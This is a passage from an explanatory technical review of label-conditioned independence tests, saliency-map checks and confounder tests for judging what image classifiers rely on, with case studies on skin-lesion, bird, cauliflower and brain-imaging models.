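The counts for dermoscopic structures come from the individual test results. They differ from the counts in the study's text, which are 1 of 9 for melanoma and 4 of 6 for seborrheic keratosis.

For asymmetry and border, all three tests agreed on all nine melanoma classifiers. This fits the purpose of the ABCD rule, which dermatologists designed to identify melanoma, not seborrheic keratosis. However, the published tables don't show whether an asymmetric outline raises or lowers the melanoma score, which a doctor would want to know before trusting the classifier. They also don't show how strong the dependence is. With 10,000 images, a correlation of 0.026 is significant at the 0.01 level but explains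 less than 0.1% of the variance in the score.

Colour appeared to matter much less than dermatologists would expect. The three melanoma classifiers that used it were all DenseNets. Reimers and colleagues suggest that deep networks may favour shape over colour, but the result may instead be due to how colour was measured. In his thesis, Reimers added three other measures of colour. The first widens the six colour ranges, and the second is the variance of the hue within the lesion. The third treats each pixel's red, green and blue values as coordinates and takes the volume that the lesion's pixels span. He found that many of the classifiers do use colour when the measure also includes saturation and brightness. The original negative result therefore applies to one way of counting colours and does not show that the classifiers ignore colour.

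### Four detections against twenty

The tests' results differed most for dermoscopic structures. Partial correlation flagged them for 4 of the 23 outputs, HSIC for 20 and FCIT for none. Reimers and colleagues infer that a lesion with many different structures is harder to classify, but not more likely to end up in any particular class.

Suppose that, within a class, lesions with few structures all score 0.2, while lesions with many score 0.1 or 0.3 equally often. The average score is 0.2 in both groups, so partial correlation and FCIT detect no dependence, but HSIC can detect the difference in spread. If this happened, the classifiers do rely on these structures, but the majority vote misses it because only one of the three tests can detect it.

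HSIC's detections may also be false alarms caused by shuffling across classes, if both the number of structures and the score vary more in some classes than in others. HSIC raised few alarms for the negative controls, but this is only weak evidence against such an error, because some controls cannot reveal it. For example, HSIC never flagged a lesion's orientation, which probably varies equally in every class.

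The settings for HSIC make the gap between 4 and 20 even more puzzling. Reimers and colleagues used only 1,000 random images and based the kernel width on ten times the mean distance between samples. A kernel this wide should make HSIC behave much like a linear test, so it should rarely give a different result from partial correlation. Their printed formula also subtracts 1/m² where the standard one subtracts 1/m. This may only be a misprint, but if their program did the same, the statistic would mostly measure whether unusual property values go with unusual scores, the pattern that unequal spreads produce. Repeating the test with shuffling within each class would show whether the detections are real.

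### Age, sex and skin colour

Partial correlation and HSIC both flagged age for 20 of the 23 outputs, while FCIT flagged it for only four. Some of this dependence may come from a coarse label. If the label records only "melanoma" or "not melanoma", the "not melanoma" class mixes conditions that affect people at different ages.

For example, suppose that half of the lesions in that class are moles, from patients with an average age of 40, and half are keratoses, from patients with an average age of 60. Ages have a standard deviation of 10 within each half. A classifier that ignores age gives moles an average score of 0.1 and keratoses 0.3, because they look different, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each half. The correlation between age and score across the class is then

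$$\frac{10 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{(100 + 100)(0.01 + 0.01)}} = 0.5.$$

Holding the exact diagnosis fixed would remove this correlation. It would not remove differences within a diagnosis, such as older patients having larger moles.

The majority vote flagged skin colour for 14 outputs, including all six for seborrheic keratosis. To measure skin colour, Reimers and colleagues took the ten-by-ten-pixel square in the top left corner of each image and reduced its colour values to the single number that captures most of their variation. Low values tend to indicate light skin, but the number must also vary with the lighting and the camera. Some of the 14 detections could therefore reflect differences between image sources.

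Sex appeared to matter for only four outputs, even though it seems to be about as easy to recognise in an image as age. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a patient's sex or age alongside the diagnosis. With balanced training data, the AUC for sex was 0.73, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 if the predictions are normally distributed. Predicted and actual ages had a correlation of 0.43, with an average error of 13 years. A network can thus learn to recognise either trait moderately well, but this does not show that a network trained only for diagnosis uses them.

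In their main experiment, Raumanns and colleagues varied the mix of patients in the training data. An ordinary diagnostic network trained mostly on men was more accurate for men, and training on balanced data removed the difference. Accuracy was highest for patients aged 50 or under in every mix, even when they made up only 5% of the training data. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and uneven pigment in older skin hide the signs of cancer. If so, a classifier could be less accurate for older patients without using age to make the diagnosis, so comparing accuracy across age groups cannot replace testing whether the classifier relies on age.

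Studies have also reached different conclusions about whether accuracy differs by sex. In *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025) used smartphone photographs of 1,179 lesions, taken by doctors in Brazil. A deep network classified 68.7% of lesions correctly in men and 65.0% in women, whatever the mix of sexes in the training data. A simple model using ten measurements of asymmetry, border and colour classified 68.4% correctly in men and 68.2% in women. The network's gap was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the p-value was calculated as if the 50 training runs were independent. All the runs used the same two test sets of 104 patients each, so the gap may be specific to those patients.

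### Opposite results for symmetry

Reimers and colleagues had already tested symmetry in 2020 with a classifier of Perez's design. At a significance level of 0.05, they found that the classifier used symmetry for seborrheic keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). The 2021 study found the reverse in all three tests for all fifteen classifiers of this design.

Sample size could explain the change for melanoma. The 2020 test used the 150 validation images of a 2017 ISIC challenge. With that many images, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the test would usually miss a correlation of 0.1, which the 2021 study would almost certainly detect.

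A larger sample should have made a real dependence for seborrheic keratosis easier to detect, so its disappearance needs another explanation. The 2020 result may have been a false positive. If neither score depended on symmetry, at least one of the two p-values would still be 0.022 or lower about 4% of the time. The test used, RCoT, also relies on a formula for large samples to calculate its p-values.

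The two studies also used different programs to measure symmetry. In 2020, Reimers and colleagues tested one classifier with two scores, and in 2021 they trained a separate classifier for each of the two conditions. HAM10000 also places seborrheic keratosis in a broader class of benign keratoses. The 2021 results deserve more weight because the sample was larger and the tests agreed, but nobody has tested the same classifier on both sets of images.

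A separate problem is that the eight-class system's training data included HAM10000. If the system had memorised these images, its scores would vary little within each class, which could help to explain why the majority vote did not flag asymmetry for any of the eight scores. However, the system classified only 54% of its training images correctly, so it had not memorised them very well. The tests also found that six of its scores depended on the border in the same images. It would still be better to test the system on new images, since a clinic would use it on those.

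### Colour and pretraining during training runs

In 2022, Penzel and colleagues tested the same twelve properties while networks were still learning. They used more than 33,000 images from the ISIC archive to train two copies of one type of network to separate melanomas from benign moles. One copy started with random weights, and the other with weights from earlier training on everyday photographs (pretraining). After each batch of training images, they ran cHSIC, RCoT and CMIknn and took a majority vote.

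The pretrained network appeared to use a quarter of the properties before it had learned anything about skin. After about 200 batches, both networks used around 60% of them. In the same study's experiment with 100 input numbers, the share fell during training instead. Penzel and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the properties, since a network needs time to learn to recognise something like a dermoscopic structure.

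Both networks relied heavily on colour, whereas the 2021 study found reliance on colour for only 6 of 23 outputs. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. In 2021, HSIC flagged colour for ten outputs, but the other tests did not confirm four of them. Penzel and colleagues' use of images from the whole archive may also have contributed. The colour count uses fixed ranges, so a camera that produces darker pictures changes the count even if the lesions are the same. If the scores also differ between image sources, they will vary with the colour count whether or not the network uses the lesion's colours.

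This possibility is realistic because both networks' scores also varied with the image number, which Penzel and colleagues think indicates the dataset an image came from. The source could then confound other properties too, including age and skin colour. An analyst could check this by shuffling only among images that share both a class and a source. Class and source are categories, so the check would avoid the difficulties of holding a continuous quantity fixed.

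Among the other medical signs, the pretrained network relied more on the border, and the one with random starting weights relied more on dermoscopic structures. A second network with random starting weights gave similar results to the first. Penzel and colleagues conclude that pretraining seems to keep a network from learning about these structures. The 2021 results fit this conclusion, because all of those networks were pretrained and the majority vote rarely flagged dermoscopic structures. But the comparison includes only one pretrained network, and p-values just on either side of 0.01 would not show a real difference between two networks.

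### Removing the signs from the images

In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) studied the same signs without a dependence test. They hid one sign at a time in the images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC challenges, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how well these networks recognised melanoma. They also tested the networks on 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, Italy, altered in the same way. The table shows the AUC for one of their two types of network, EfficientNet-B3.

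| Alteration | ISIC images | Modena images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Copy one quarter of the lesion onto the others as mirror images | 0.945 | 0.769 |
| Cover the border with a thick black line | 0.961 | 0.790 |
| Convert to greyscale | 0.956 | 0.767 |
| Scale every lesion to 80% of the image | 0.972 | 0.810 |
| Keep only the silhouette | 0.802 | 0.703 |

Hiding a single sign made little difference. This is compatible with the finding that melanoma classifiers use asymmetry and border, because each new network could learn to use whatever signs remained. The experiment measures how necessary a sign is, not whether a network trained on normal images relies on it. Some alterations also remove more than the intended sign; the mirrored images keep only a quarter of the original lesion.

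Colour mattered more for the other network, ResNet-152, when the images came from a new hospital. Converting the images to greyscale lowered its AUC from 0.957 to 0.942 on the ISIC images, but from 0.787 to 0.686 on the images from Modena. This is further evidence against the idea that networks make little use of colour.

Bolelli and colleagues also dispute earlier claims that the ISIC images contain strong biases. In 2019, Alceu Bissoto and colleagues covered the lesions with black boxes and found that networks could still recognise melanoma, with an AUC of 0.71 when the boxes covered at least 70% of the image. They attributed this to biases in the rest of the picture. Bolelli and colleagues object that the box still reveals the lesion's size. Without a network, they used the share of the image that the lesion covers as the score and got an AUC of 0.72 on the ISIC images, but only 0.62 when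 the boxes covered at least 70% of the image. The figures come from different sets of images, but they suggest that size explains part of Bissoto's result, though perhaps not all.

Bolelli and colleagues do not conclude that the ISIC images are free of bias, and they did not test the effects of age, sex or skin colour. The large drop in AUC at Modena could mean the networks had learned shortcuts that were no longer available, since rulers and ink marks are rare in those images and coloured patches are absent. Different cameras, lighting and patients could also have caused the drop.

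The finding about size also affects how to read the 2021 study, which did not test size. Suppose that, within a class, larger lesions tend to have more ragged outlines and come from older patients. A classifier that used only size would then appear to use asymmetry, border and age. The border measurement, 4πA/P², doesn't prevent this, because although enlarging a lesion without changing its shape leaves the value the same, large lesions may still have lower values than small ones.

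## Checking what a heatmap highlights

If the heatmaps of many images highlight the same part of an object, such as the sparrow's yellow spot, that part is a natural candidate for testing. For a skin lesion, Reimers and colleagues suggest testing the shape, symmetry and mean colour.

To test whether a classifier relies on a region that a heatmap highlights, an analyst first outlines that region in every image, including those where the heatmap left it unmarked. The analyst then measures simple properties, such as whether the region is present, how much of the image it covers and its mean colour, and checks whether the classifier's score varies with them within a class. If the score varies with colour but not with area, the classifier may rely on the region's colour, which is a more precise hypothesis than the heatmap could give. If the score varies with none of the measurements, that is evidence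 against those readings of the heatmap, but the classifier may still use something else about the region, such as its texture.

It is best to test a region on images other than those whose heatmaps suggested it. Anyone who looks through enough heatmaps will find some region that coincides with high scores by chance, and a test on the same images would repeat the coincidence. Testing several measurements also makes false alarms more likely. Four independent tests at the 0.05 level produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Dividing the level by the number of tests prevents this increase.

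### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can mark a region for reasons that have little to do with what the classifier learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. This destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change substantially.

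Randomizing the classifier's layers changed the maps of the plain gradient, which measures how fast the score changes with each pixel. It also changed the maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer to mark coarse regions. Guided backpropagation, which traces the score back to the pixels but drops negative contributions, gave nearly the same map however many layers were randomized.

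Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by pixel values, and the outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the score, became unrelated to the original signs almost at once. A person who looks only at which pixels stand out could miss this change.

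For the second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked plausible parts of handwritten digits. An edge detector, which uses no classifier, also produces images much like some heatmaps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed, reporting that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed the check. With a single object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to mark. The original check can therefore be too strict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls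 the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative.

The problem persists in newer results. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied the first check to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. After the final classification layer was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, the correlation was 0.75, and it fell below 0.4 only when earlier layers were randomised too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a correlation of about 1.00 for one of its own methods, SplitLRP, after randomising the last three layers of a network.

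### Different heatmaps for the same predictions

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that a heatmap can also change when the predictions do not. They trained a network to read handwritten digits whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a unit in that layer computes wᵀx + b and the inputs shift by m, the new constant is

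$$b' = b - w^{\top} m, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^{\top}(x + m) + b' = w^{\top}x + b.$$

The two networks have identical scores for every digit, identical gradients, and the same accuracy of 98.3%. But gradient-times-input assigns a black pixel 0 in the first network and minus the gradient in the second, so the heatmaps differ.

Integrated gradients compares an image with a reference image. With a reference of all zeros, its maps also differed between the two networks. One can defend the method, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so the two maps compare the image with different references. When the reference was black for both networks, the maps were the same. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, which made the checkerboard appear in the maps even with the black reference.

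The label-conditioned test does not have this problem, because the property, the label and the score are the same for both networks, so the result must be the same. Guided backpropagation also gave identical maps for both networks but failed the check with random weights, so one check cannot replace the other.

### Finding shortcuts that nobody has named

People often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts they do not yet know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then inserted the same addition into images of other classes and measured how many the classifier switched to that class. They required more than 85% to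 switch for a classifier that relied on the addition, and no more than 10% for one that ignored it.

They then ran both kinds of classifier on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the similarity across four heatmap methods, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Task | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
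|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The maps marked the tag whenever it was present. For dog breeds, the plain gradient map was even slightly closer to the ideal for the classifier that ignored the tag (0.76 against 0.71). None of the methods reliably detected reliance on the blurred background.

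In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw only the predictions gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4. Heatmaps lowered the median only to 3, even when participants knew which shortcuts to look for. The only group that rejected the classifier (median 2) knew about the possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts instead of heatmaps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

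Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked what determines whether a heatmap marks a watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

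All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, while the kind of training data explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly respond to striking structures in the image. They did not test Grad-CAM. They also discarded the signs of the values, which were the part that changed most in the 2018 checks, although people usually read heatmaps this way too, by looking at what stands out.

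A label-conditioned test would suit these photographs well. If the watermarks were assigned at random within each class, they are independent of everything else in the picture. A difference in scores between dog photographs with and without a watermark would then show an effect of the watermark itself.

A heatmap also cannot mark a shortcut that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a classifier that learned to tell sheep from cows with the help of a pasted patch. It often mistook sheep without the patch for cows, but a Grad-CAM map of such a mistake cannot show the absent patch. A test can include the patch's absence as a value of the property, as long as some images in the class have the patch and others do not.

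*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* combines heatmaps with a statistical test across a whole dataset. It divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance to each of three networks: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the examined network's ranking is more similar to the attribute network's than the balanced network's ranking is, this suggests a shortcut. Nobody has to name the visual cue, but the method needs balanced training data, and its results can be no better than the heatmaps.

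### When the heatmap is right and the test is wrong

A classifier may have good reason to use a part of the image that contains no information about the label. Suppose that s and e are independent noise and that the input consists of two numbers,

$$x_1 = Y + s + e, \qquad x_2 = s.$$

On its own, x₂ contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from x₁ removes some of the noise in x₁. A well-trained classifier would compute P = x₁ − x₂ = Y + e. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, count it as a false positive when an explanation marks a suppressor, and propose a method to reduce these false positives.

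Marking x₂ is correct under the definition of reliance used here, however, because changing x₂ alone changes the score. The label-conditioned test gives the wrong answer because Y + e is independent of s within each class. This exact cancellation violates faithfulness, and training tends to produce it because it makes the classifier more accurate.

The watermark could act as a suppressor where it covers part of an animal. A network might use the part of the watermark in the background to cancel out the part over the animal. Adding the whole watermark would then leave the score unchanged, but altering only the background part would change it. A heatmap and a test of the watermark's presence could therefore give different results and both be correct, because they measure the effects of different changes to the image.

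### Two sparrows and 120 photographs

Birdwatchers tell the two sparrows from the earlier example apart by two marks. The white-throated sparrow has the yellow spots, called lores, and a white throat, while the white-crowned sparrow has neither. In 2020, Reimers and colleagues tested whether a neural network uses these marks. The network had learned from a large collection of wildlife photographs and then from CUB200, a smaller collection of bird photographs. The researchers restricted its output to the two species. For all 120 CUB200 photographs of these species, they measured each mark's mean hue and the share of the image it covers.

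None of the four properties was significant at the 0.05 level. The p-values were 0.406 for the area of the lores, 0.446 for their colour, 0.404 for the area of the throat marking and 0.330 for its colour. Reimers and colleagues conclude that the marks are irrelevant to the classifier. They are not surprised, because networks often use complex properties that people find hard to interpret.

The sample is too small for that conclusion. We can estimate the power of a simple correlation test with Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

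$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-4}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{116}} \approx 0.093.$$

The standard error uses n − 4 instead of the usual n − 3 because the test holds the label fixed. If the true within-class correlation is 0.25, z is about 0.255, or 2.75 standard errors. Significance requires 1.96, and chance variation would bring the result below this about 21% of the time, so the power is 79%. If the correlation is 0.15, z is 1.63 standard errors and the power is 37%. Raising the power to 80% for this smaller correlation would take about 350 photographs.

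The real power was probably lower, because only photographs of the white-throated sparrow can show whether the score varies with a mark's area or colour. If half of the 120 photographs are of this species, the power of a simple correlation test falls to 49% for a correlation of 0.25 and to 21% for one of 0.15.

Reimers and colleagues also used all the photographs of both species and mention no separate test set, so the network had probably seen some of them in training. Its scores may therefore vary little within a class. They used a test called RCoT, whose designers advise replacing its large-sample formula with shuffling when there are fewer than 500 cases.

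The results for the two areas also hint that the test has low power. A mark covers more of the image when the bird does, and in everyday photographs the same test found that the score depends on an object's area for most classes. If the sparrow network also gives higher scores to birds that cover more of the image, the test should have detected a dependence on the area of the marks, even if the network did not use the marks.

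A confidence interval would have shown the uncertainty. In a simple correlation test with 120 photographs, a p-value of 0.404 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 or −0.08. If the correlation is positive, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.25. That range includes both zero and correlations strong enough to matter.

### Coloured patches and children's moles

The coloured patches in skin images are a clearer example of a heatmap that led to a test. Laura Rieger and colleagues had found heatmaps suggesting that a skin cancer classifier used the patches. In 2021, Reimers and colleagues measured the area of the patches and tested whether 23 classifier outputs depended on it. At least two of their three tests indicated dependence for 22 of the outputs, and all three tests agreed for the nine melanoma classifiers.

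No malignant image has a patch, so the evidence comes only from differences among benign images. Over 9,000 of the 10,000 test images come from SONIC, a study of moles in children and the main source of the patches. Benign images from other sources mostly have no patch, and they may come from older patients, be taken with different cameras and show different kinds of lesion. A classifier that responded to any of these differences would give scores that vary with patch area even if it ignored the patches.

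Comparing only SONIC images would remove most of these differences. This should be possible, since many but not all of the images in that study have large patches. The comparison would not help if patch size depended on something else that affects the score, such as the mole's position on the body.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of the patches directly by adding them to images. They trained a standard network, VGG16, on images from the same archive, in which 46% of the benign images had patches. They then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch would cover the lesion. The network recognised 88.6% of the malignant lesions without patches but only 19.1% with them. Its prediction changed from malignant to benign for 69.5% of all the images.

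Some of this effect came from the pasting itself. Nauta and colleagues also trained a network on images in which they had replaced every patch with generated skin, so that it could not learn the shortcut. Pasted patches still switched 33.5% of its predictions. Filling the same areas with generated skin had little effect, so the switches did not happen because the patches covered something important. They suspect that the second network gave unreliable scores because it had never seen a patch. The difference between 69.5% and 33.5% is therefore better evidence of a learned shortcut than 69.5% alone, though the unfamiliar patches may not have affected both networks equally.

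They also removed patches from benign images. The table shows the percentage of benign images that each network classified correctly.

| Benign test images | Original network | Network trained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| With their patches | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same images, patches replaced with skin | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Images that never had a patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

These figures roughly separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rest of the image. The original network's accuracy differs by 46 percentage points between benign images with and without patches. Removing the patches reduces this gap by 21 points, leaving 25. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to occur in images that are easier to classify, which is plausible if most of the images with patches show children's moles.

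For the second network, removing the patches causes a drop of less than one point, but the two groups of images still differ by 41 points. A label-conditioned test of patch area would very probably flag this network too, and almost all of the dependence it detected would come from other differences between the images. The 22 positive results from 2021 are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests. The experiment with pasted patches makes it likely that many of those classifiers did use the patches, since they learned from similar data, but Nauta and colleagues tested a different network.

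### Cauliflowers and a correction based on heatmaps

In the third case, researchers used heatmaps to correct a classifier, and a later study tested the original and corrected versions. Kierdorf and Roscher (2023, *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*) trained a network to predict from drone images whether a cauliflower would be ready for harvest within three days. Farmers judge this by the size of the head, which is usually hidden under leaves.

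One study computed a Grad-CAM map for each of 196 validation images and sorted the maps into eight groups by similarity. In one group, about 95% of the predictions were wrong, so the study reversed the prediction for any new image whose map fell into that group. This raised accuracy on 194 test images from 72.41% to 88.14% without retraining.

Such a large gain suggests that the maps contain information about the network's errors, but that depends on how the maps were made. A Grad-CAM map explains the score of one chosen class, and Kierdorf and Roscher do not state whether they chose the predicted class or the true one. Maps for the true class could reveal the errors, because the network finds little evidence for that class in an image it misclassifies. Nobody could make such maps in a field, where the true class is still unknown.

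Later in 2023, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, tested eight properties on the same 194 images. They used CMIknn, cHSIC and RCoT at a significance level of 0.01, with shuffling for RCoT because the sample was small. Both versions appeared to use the head's diameter and the image's average brightness. Neither appeared to use the plant's diameter, its position in the field or the amount of weeds. The tests flagged the recording date only for the original version.

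The result for head diameter fits the heatmaps. In four of the eight groups, the average map marked the centre of the image, where the hidden head usually is. The test also showed that the score varies with the size of the head, but not detectably with the size of the whole plant. Brightness and date have no location in the image for a heatmap to mark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that properties spread over the whole image, such as a colour cast, are hard to assess from heatmaps when several of them overlap.

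Penzel and colleagues conclude that the correction reduced the network's bias towards the date. Their plots support this in one sense, because within each class the scores rise with the date less steeply after the correction than before it. The loss of significance does not show that the network has stopped relying on the date.

The correction does not change the network. Every image outside the unreliable group keeps its original score, so any clues to the date that affected that score still affect it just as much. The correction does change the overall pattern, because it reverses errors that add to the trend, such as a high score given on a late, sunny day to a plant that was not ready. Reversing such an error weakens the trend.

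A weaker trend is also much harder to detect in 194 images. If the correction reduced the within-class correlation between date and score from 0.25 to 0.125, the power of a simple correlation test at the 0.01 level would fall from 83% to 20%. The test would most likely flag the date before the correction but not after it, even though half of the correlation remained.

The result for brightness is another reason for doubt. Penzel and colleagues estimate that the date and the brightness share about 0.76 units of information. If the units are nats, four dates can carry at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so brightness provides more than half of the information about the date. The corrected version still appears to use brightness, so it should also depend somewhat on the date unless another influence cancels that dependence.

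The original finding is uncertain too. Cauliflower heads grow between recording dates, so among plants that are not yet ready, those photographed later probably have larger heads. A network that used only signs of head size would then give scores that vary with the date.

Penzel and colleagues also tested a network trained on everyday photographs but not on cauliflowers, and the tests flagged none of the eight properties. They take this to confirm that the other versions learned to use the properties during training on cauliflowers. But brightening an image probably has some effect on this network's score, so here too the tests may have missed a weak influence.

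An analyst could test whether the correction reduced the dependence on the date by comparing the two versions' scores on the same 194 images. For each version, the analyst would compute the within-class correlation between score and date, then take the difference between the two correlations. Repeating this on many random resamples of the images would give an interval for each correlation and for the difference. If the interval for the difference excluded zero, that would be evidence of a reduction, and the interval for the corrected version's correlation would show how much dependence could remain.

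## Confounding and fairness in medical prediction

Researchers in other fields have arrived at the label-conditioned test for different reasons. In medical research, a model that seems to detect a disease may instead be detecting the patients' age or the scanner that took their images. In fairness research, a common question is whether a model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. Both concerns lead researchers to ask whether a prediction still varies with a property among people with the same true outcome.

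Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, calls his version the partial confounder test. It takes the true outcome Y, a model's prediction P and a suspected confounder X, such as how much people moved their heads in the scanner. The null hypothesis is that X and P are independent given Y (X ⊥ P | Y). Spisak holds the outcome fixed for the same reason Reimers does.

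### Permuting the confounder

Many medical outcomes are continuous, such as a score on an intelligence test, so an analyst can't shuffle within classes. Spisak instead shuffles the confounder while preserving its relation to the outcome. He fits a smooth curve that predicts the confounder from the outcome, and assumes that deviations from the curve are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere. For a categorical confounder, such as the imaging centre, he estimates the probability of each category at each outcome.

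An algorithm by Berrett and colleagues then repeatedly pairs up participants at random and decides whether to swap their confounder values. For participants i and j, the odds of a swap are

$$\frac{q(x_j \mid y_i)\,q(x_i \mid y_j)}{q(x_i \mid y_i)\,q(x_j \mid y_j)},$$

where q(x | y) is the estimated probability density of the confounder value x at outcome y. Suppose that the curve predicts ages of 28 and 30 for two participants, that the spread around it is 4 years, and that the participants are actually 26 and 34. The odds of a swap are exp(−8 × 2/16), or about 0.37, which is a probability of 27%. If both had the same outcome, the probability would be 50%, as in ordinary shuffling.

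After many swaps, the confounder is related to the outcome about as strongly as before, but it is connected to the predictions only through the outcome. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which the confounder explains at least as much of the variation in the predictions (R²) as it did in the original data.

The test makes no assumptions about the distribution of the predictions, which is useful because that distribution can have almost any shape. But it requires a good estimate of how the confounder depends on the outcome. In Spisak's simulations, the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% except when the data was extremely skewed. With 1,000 participants, the test detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 participants, the confounder had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect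 it 75% to 98% of the time.

Spisak's full confounder test has a different null hypothesis, P ⊥ Y | X. It tests whether the confounder alone could explain why the predictions match the outcomes, and it permutes the outcome instead of the confounder. A small p-value is desirable here because it indicates that the predictions contain information about the outcome beyond what the confounder provides. That information may still come from another, unmeasured confounder. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) applied both tests to models that predict sleep health from brain data.

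### Scan dates, imaging centres and head movement

Spisak tested two models that use functional connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One predicts the intelligence test scores of 999 healthy participants in the Human Connectome Project. The other predicts which of 866 participants in ABIDE, a collection of scans from many centres, have an autism diagnosis.

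He also tested two common corrections. Feature regression subtracts the part of each connectivity value that the confounder predicts, and ComBat adjusts the data to remove differences between batches. The table shows the R² between the confounder and the predictions, with the p-value of the partial confounder test in brackets.

| Prediction and confounder | No correction | Feature regression | ComBat |
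|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, acquisition batch | 0.071 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (1.0) | 0.013 (0.65) |
| Intelligence, age group | 0.034 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (0.95) | 0.005 (0.16) |
| Autism, imaging centre | 0.169 (<0.0001) | 0.004 (1.0) | 0.050 (0.009) |
| Autism, head movement | 0.111 (<0.0001) | 0.002 (0.51) | 0.002 (0.59) |

Without correction, all four confounders were significantly related to the predictions. People scanned later in the project got higher predicted intelligence, and people who moved more got a higher predicted probability of autism. ComBat did not fully remove the differences between imaging centres.

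The uncorrected models did not depend only on these confounders. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports p-values below 0.0001 for the full confounder test in all four uncorrected cases.

The result for the acquisition batch was new, and intelligence itself does not easily explain it. The R² was 0.032 between batch and test score and 0.095 between test score and prediction. If the batch were related to the predictions only through the test score, and the relations were linear, the R² between batch and prediction would be 0.032 × 0.095 ≈ 0.003. The observed value is more than twenty times as large.

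Error in the test scores probably does not explain the value of 0.071. Holding a score fixed does not hold ability fixed, because the score measures ability imperfectly, and Spisak suggests that the mix of participants may have changed as the project became better known. But if a share r of the variance in the scores reflects real ability, the expected R² rises only to 0.003/r². Reaching 0.071 would require r to be about 0.2, meaning that four fifths of the variance in the scores is noise. The comparison is rough, since Spisak uses a substitute for R² with categories, but it suggests that the model responds to something else about the scans that changed over time.

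Correcting for batch or age raised the R² of the intelligence predictions from 0.095 to between 0.114 and 0.122. Correcting for head movement slightly lowered the autism model's AUC, from 0.71 to 0.69 or 0.70. The correction may have removed a shortcut, or it may have removed real signs of autism that occur more often in people who move.

For autism, the analyst could avoid modelling the confounder altogether by shuffling within each diagnosis, since the diagnosis has only two values.

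### Shuffling diagnoses within age groups

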